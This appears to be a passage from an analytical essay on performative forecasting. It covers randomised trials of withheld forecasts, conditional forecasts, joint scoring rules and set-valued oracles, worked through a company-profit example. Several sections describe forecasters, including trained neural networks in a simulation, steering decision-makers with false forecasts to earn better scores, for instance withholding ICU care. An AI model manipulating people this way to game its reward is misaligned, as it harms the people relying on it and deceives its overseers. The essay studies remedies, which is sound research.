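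The trial would have to be very large. When Wilson and colleagues planned their trial, they expected 24.5 per cent of patients to have a bad outcome. Suppose that is the rate under one kind of withholding and the rate under another is 22 per cent. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 per cent level. Comparing all five things staff might see would take about 30,000 patients, and Wilson and colleagues' six hospitals would need about nine years to enrol them. The comparison with hospitals that never had the software would need many more hospitals. A trial of how staff behave, such as which tests they order, could be smaller, because the alerts changed behaviour more than outcomes.

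### One market and one electorate

A hospital trial works because what staff see about one patient mostly affects that patient. Imai and colleagues state this as an assumption of no interference between cases. The assumption fails when a whole market reads the same forecast.

Suppose researchers show the oracle's forecast of 6 for company 20 to investors who hold half of the money, and hide it from the rest. Under the formula used earlier for partial delivery, the profit is 6 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 6.9. Both groups own shares in the same company, so comparing the company's profit between them gives an effect of zero, even though publishing to everyone raises the profit by 1.8. The trial could still measure how the forecast changes what each group buys, but it can't measure the effect on profit because it has no comparable company whose forecast is hidden from everyone.

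Researchers could randomise companies instead, publishing forecasts for some and hiding them for others. That would work in the simulation of 26 companies, where a forecast affects only the company it is about. But real investors may move money out of companies whose forecasts are hidden, and the damage to those companies would then look like a benefit of publishing.

The remaining possibility is to randomise dates. A single market can receive a forecast in some months and not in others, which is how a counterfactual oracle would get its training data. This works only if forecasts are frequent and the effect of each fades before the next draw. National elections are too infrequent. If a country votes every four years and the operators erase one forecast in ten, they will wait 40 years on average for the first election without a forecast. By then, the voters, the parties and the ways forecasts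 reach people will have changed.

Adopting a system everywhere also limits what later trials can measure. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes an alert that covers more than 3 million people in Wales, in hospitals and primary care. Researchers could still silence it for randomly chosen patients, but they would struggle to find Welsh clinicians who had never worked with it. To include such clinicians in a comparison, they would need records from earlier years or other countries.

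Small experiments can still measure one part of the response to a market-wide forecast. Researchers could show some investors a refusal notice, others a blank page and others an old forecast, and ask each group what profit it expects and how much it would invest. Their answers would replace the guess that investors read a refusal as a forecast of 1. Researchers would still need a model of how investors react to one another to get from those answers to the company's profit, and an experiment on isolated investors cannot test that model.

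## Forecasting given the response instead of given no forecast

We may never observe how a market or an election turns out without a forecast, but a forecaster may not need to know this. A forecast about people changes events because people respond to it, so the forecaster could instead state what will happen under each response they might make. Nobody would then have to imagine a world in which the forecast was never delivered.

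### One forecast for each response

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls such a set of forecasts a *conditional forecast*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes one when it predicts average temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution.

Their main example concerns Covid-19. Let A be 1 if policymakers impose social distancing and 0 if they do not, and let Y be 1 if many cases follow and 0 if few do. Suppose distancing always works, so that Y = 1 − A, and policymakers impose it whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. A forecast of 0.9 then leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 0.2 leads to no distancing and many cases. Any single-number forecast is wrong, because the response jumps at one half and there is no fixed point, meaning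 a forecast that equals the chance of many cases once policymakers have responded to it.

Suppose a conditional forecast gives the probability of many cases as 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policymakers who read it choose distancing and get few cases, so the second probability is correct. The first is also correct, but nobody can check it because distancing took place. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for the responses that can occur after its publication, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for those that cannot.

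The conditional forecast works here because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision on distancing. In causal terms, A separates the forecast F from the outcome, and so

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call such a target *forecast-invariant*. Their first theorem concerns a modeller who knows the causal diagram but not the equations behind it. For this modeller, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if A separates the forecast from the outcome in the diagram. Without separation, some path from the forecast to the outcome avoids A, and one can write equations along that path that make the outcome contradict whatever the forecast states. A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case without separation. For example, Company 20 has a correct forecast of 10.5 without conditioning on anything.

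According to *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, a seemingly accurate prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can mislead triage decisions and so turn out to be false. A conditional forecast would give the patient's risk under each triage decision instead of a single figure that depends on an unstated decision.

### Accuracy can still reward a false forecast

Separation stops the forecast from influencing the outcome of a given response, but the forecast can still influence which response people choose. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and another has a 25 per cent chance, and a person takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the person takes the first option and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 20 per cent for the first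 option, the person takes the second, which halves their chance of a good result but lowers the expected error to about 0.19. This is steering, as with the biased coin, and the false forecast is never checked because the person doesn't take the first option.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that, if nothing is known about how people choose, ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee a correct forecast even for the response that occurs. For example, suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance under one response and a 90 per cent chance under another, and people choose the second response only if the forecaster announces exactly 80 per cent for it. An honest forecaster announces 90 per cent, so people choose the first response and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 80 per cent instead, the expected squared error is 0.10, of which 0.09 comes from the event's own unpredictability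 and 0.01 from the wrong forecast, so the false forecast scores better.

One remedy is to stop charging the forecaster for unpredictability. As with the counterfactual oracle, the expected squared error includes a part that reflects only the forecaster's mistake. For a forecast f of an event whose true chance is p, that part is (p − f)². Given n cases with the same response, of which a share p̂ turned out "yes", the quantity

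(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

equals (p − f)² on average. A forecaster charged this amount gains nothing by steering people towards predictable responses. But the formula needs at least two cases for each response. A hospital with thousands of patients can supply them, whereas company 20 has one profit a year.

Another remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out for the person who took it, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This requires someone to score how good each outcome is. A third remedy is to choose the response at random with known probabilities and give more weight to scores from rare responses. The counterfactual oracle is similar to this, but it needs only one entry, for acting without the forecast.

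### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects to the last two remedies because specifying what people value is difficult, and because people often cannot commit to a terrible action just because a random draw selected it. Hudson instead proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other.

In the example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient dies 90 per cent of the time without extra care and 20 per cent of the time with it. A forecaster who can give only one number does best by announcing exactly 70 per cent, because that is the closest forecast to 90 per cent that does not trigger extra care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not solve the problem by itself. Deaths at a rate of 90 per cent are easier to predict than deaths at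 20 per cent, with expected errors of 0.09 and 0.16. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that extra care would raise the death rate above 90 per cent, so that the hospital withholds it.

Suppose two forecasters each predict the death rate both with and without extra care, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. For each action, the hospital believes whichever forecast is more favourable. If both falsely claim a 95 per cent death rate with extra care, either can switch to the true 20 per cent. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.75², or about 0.56. A forecaster who falsely claims a 10 per cent death rate without care persuades the hospital to withhold it, but then loses to an honest rival by 0.8², or 0.64. If both are honest, each scores zero whatever the hospital does, so neither benefits from the more predictable deaths.

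Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker takes the action they would have preferred with full information, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters have no incentive to misstate their forecasts for the other actions, though these may still be somewhat inaccurate. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only a zero-sum rule can achieve this. The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information, which would not be true of rival companies.

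In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks that could improve their scores by influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the simulated user did worse than with competing networks. Hudson also retrained networks that had already learned to steer the choice. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced the steering faster and further than training in which forecasts could not influence the choice. Training without influence resembles learning only from erased answers. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, one participant likewise doubted that training only where predictions have no effect would produce incentives that generalise as intended. The simulation is far too simple to show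 whether these results would hold for a capable system.

### Versions of the response

Hudson's forecasters predict what would happen under each response people are considering, and their forecasts depend on how precisely people describe those responses. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying what they would order at each. The forecaster can then influence the order, for instance by predicting that the diner will not enjoy the meal, so that they choose something cheap. The problem of versions therefore applies to the response as well as the message.

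"Social distancing" has versions too. Suppose people obey the rules only when the entry for distancing is alarming. If the entry predicts few cases, people relax and there are many, but if it predicts many, people obey and there are few. No entry for distancing is correct, so the problem that conditioning solved recurs within this response. The modeller can solve it by listing "an order that people obey" and "an order that people ignore" as separate responses.

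Versions can differ without causing this problem. One region might close its schools and another might require people to stay two metres apart. If the forecast does not influence which measure a region chooses, the entry for distancing is an average over the measures, like VanderWeele and Hernán's overall effect, and a correct entry still exists. Separation therefore requires less than treatment-variation irrelevance, because the versions can lead to different outcomes as long as the forecast does not influence which one occurs.

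Information hidden from the forecaster can also break the separation. Suppose policymakers see hospital reports that the forecaster does not. If they impose distancing after a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably bad, so more cases are likely than when distancing follows an alarming forecast. The outcome given distancing then depends on the forecast, even though the forecast influences cases only through the policy. If the forecaster can see the reports, it can condition on them, and Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. They admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

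Company 20 passes the test if the list of responses is detailed enough. Let the response be the figure x that investors act on. Whatever the oracle publishes, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6x, or 6 if investors act on no figure. The oracle can publish this whole rule and it will remain true. But investors who read it might notice that 10.5 is the only figure that would come true if they acted on it, and so act on it. Publishing the rule could therefore still disturb the market.

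Suppose the list has only two responses, "investors buy" (they act on a figure above 3) and "investors sell", and investors who buy act on the entry b that the oracle gave for buying. The profit is then 4.2 + 0.6b, so the entry is correct only if b is 10.5, the same fixed point as for an ordinary published forecast. Finer categories reduce the problem. If investors act on a figure between 6 and 7, the profit is between 7.8 and 8.4, so the choice of figure within that category can change the profit by at most 0.6.

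The theorem of Boeken and colleagues suggests an inference about withheld forecasts, although they do not apply it to that case. If notices and silences, like published forecasts, affect the outcome only through the listed responses, then methods of withholding can produce different outcomes only if they lead to different responses, as in Pearl's formula for actions that work through a single variable. For company 20, an old forecast of 4 left on display and a newly published forecast of 4 both give a profit of 6.6.

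The inference, like Pearl's formula, fails if delivery affects the profit by a route other than the response. Suppose a lender reads only the oracle's page and lends money to company 20 whenever the oracle forecasts a profit of at least 8, and the loan adds 1 to the profit. If investors act on a figure of 8, the profit is 10 when the oracle published that figure and 9 when a rival did. Adding the lender's decision to the list of responses restores the separation between delivery and profit. Boeken and colleagues show that merging such responses into one variable can hide a separation that the detailed diagram contains, so the causal diagram should keep them apart.

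Even with a complete list, an operator cannot tell from the conditional forecast which response each method of withholding would produce, so they still need the survey of investors that Pearl's calculation required. Hudson's method instead settles the remaining vagueness by assuming that decision-makers will pick the best action within whichever group they choose. They can then compare broad groups of actions first and narrower ones later. Ten comparisons are enough to reduce a thousand actions to one if each comparison halves the list. This suits a diner or a hospital, which can choose its own version of the response, but not thousands of investors, who do not choose together.

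### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a simpler reason to reject forecasts that assume the answer is never delivered. A person who reads an oracle's answer knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the forecast describes the wrong world. People who want a warning about a danger they hope to prevent may still want such a forecast, but Heitzig is right about someone who wants to know what will happen next.

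Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence events, but he objects to letting the oracle choose among several self-fulfilling ones. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Any of the answers 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become accurate if announced. The question gives no basis for choosing among them, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future on other grounds.

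He would have the oracle report a set of values by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. Readers may narrow the set down and act on part of it, so Heitzig requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must contain exactly the results that readers could bring about by acting on some part of it. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that one. The question becomes which outcomes could follow from this answer, depending on how people interpret it.

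The calculation starts from the empty set. Heitzig interprets f(∅) as the reaction to a refusal to answer, which makes it a baseline without information. The next step assumes that a higher announced figure never lowers the outcome, and that a range never produces a result outside those its individual values would produce. Under these conditions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements starting at the baseline would reach. After rescaling, company 20 meets the conditions if investors who read a range act on some figure inside it. Repeated announcements starting from its baseline of 6 climb to 10.5, as in the retraining loop, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

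Every set that satisfies the rule contains the baseline, because the empty set is part of every set. But investors who act on a figure between 6 and 10.5 produce a profit of at least 7.8. The stretch from 6 to 7.8 is in the answer only because of what would happen if they had no figure, which is the world Heitzig wanted to avoid. The baseline also depends on the method of withholding:

| What "no answer" means for company 20 | Baseline | Range reported |
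|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion | 6 | 6 to 10.5 |
| Last quarter's forecast of 4 stays on display | 6.6 | 6.6 to 10.5 |
| A refusal that investors misread | 4.8 | 4.8 to 10.5 |
| A second oracle publishes 6 | 7.8 | 7.8 to 10.5 |

Company 20 has only one fixed point, so the upper end of its range never changes. The startup's range is more sensitive because its middle value, 0.8, is a tipping point, from which any slight disturbance moves the outcome towards 0.1 or 0.9. If its investors also meet the two conditions, the oracle reports "0.82 to 0.9" when silence would leave the chance of success at 0.82, and "0.1 to 0.78" when a refusal notice would lower it to 0.78. Heitzig proposes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. It would give a range of 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases, which would be much less informative to the founder.

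Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate reactions to reports the oracle never makes, since we can observe outcomes only after the report it gives. Randomly withheld answers are the obvious source for the baseline, but they give the right one only if operators withhold answers in the same way the oracle would decline to give them.
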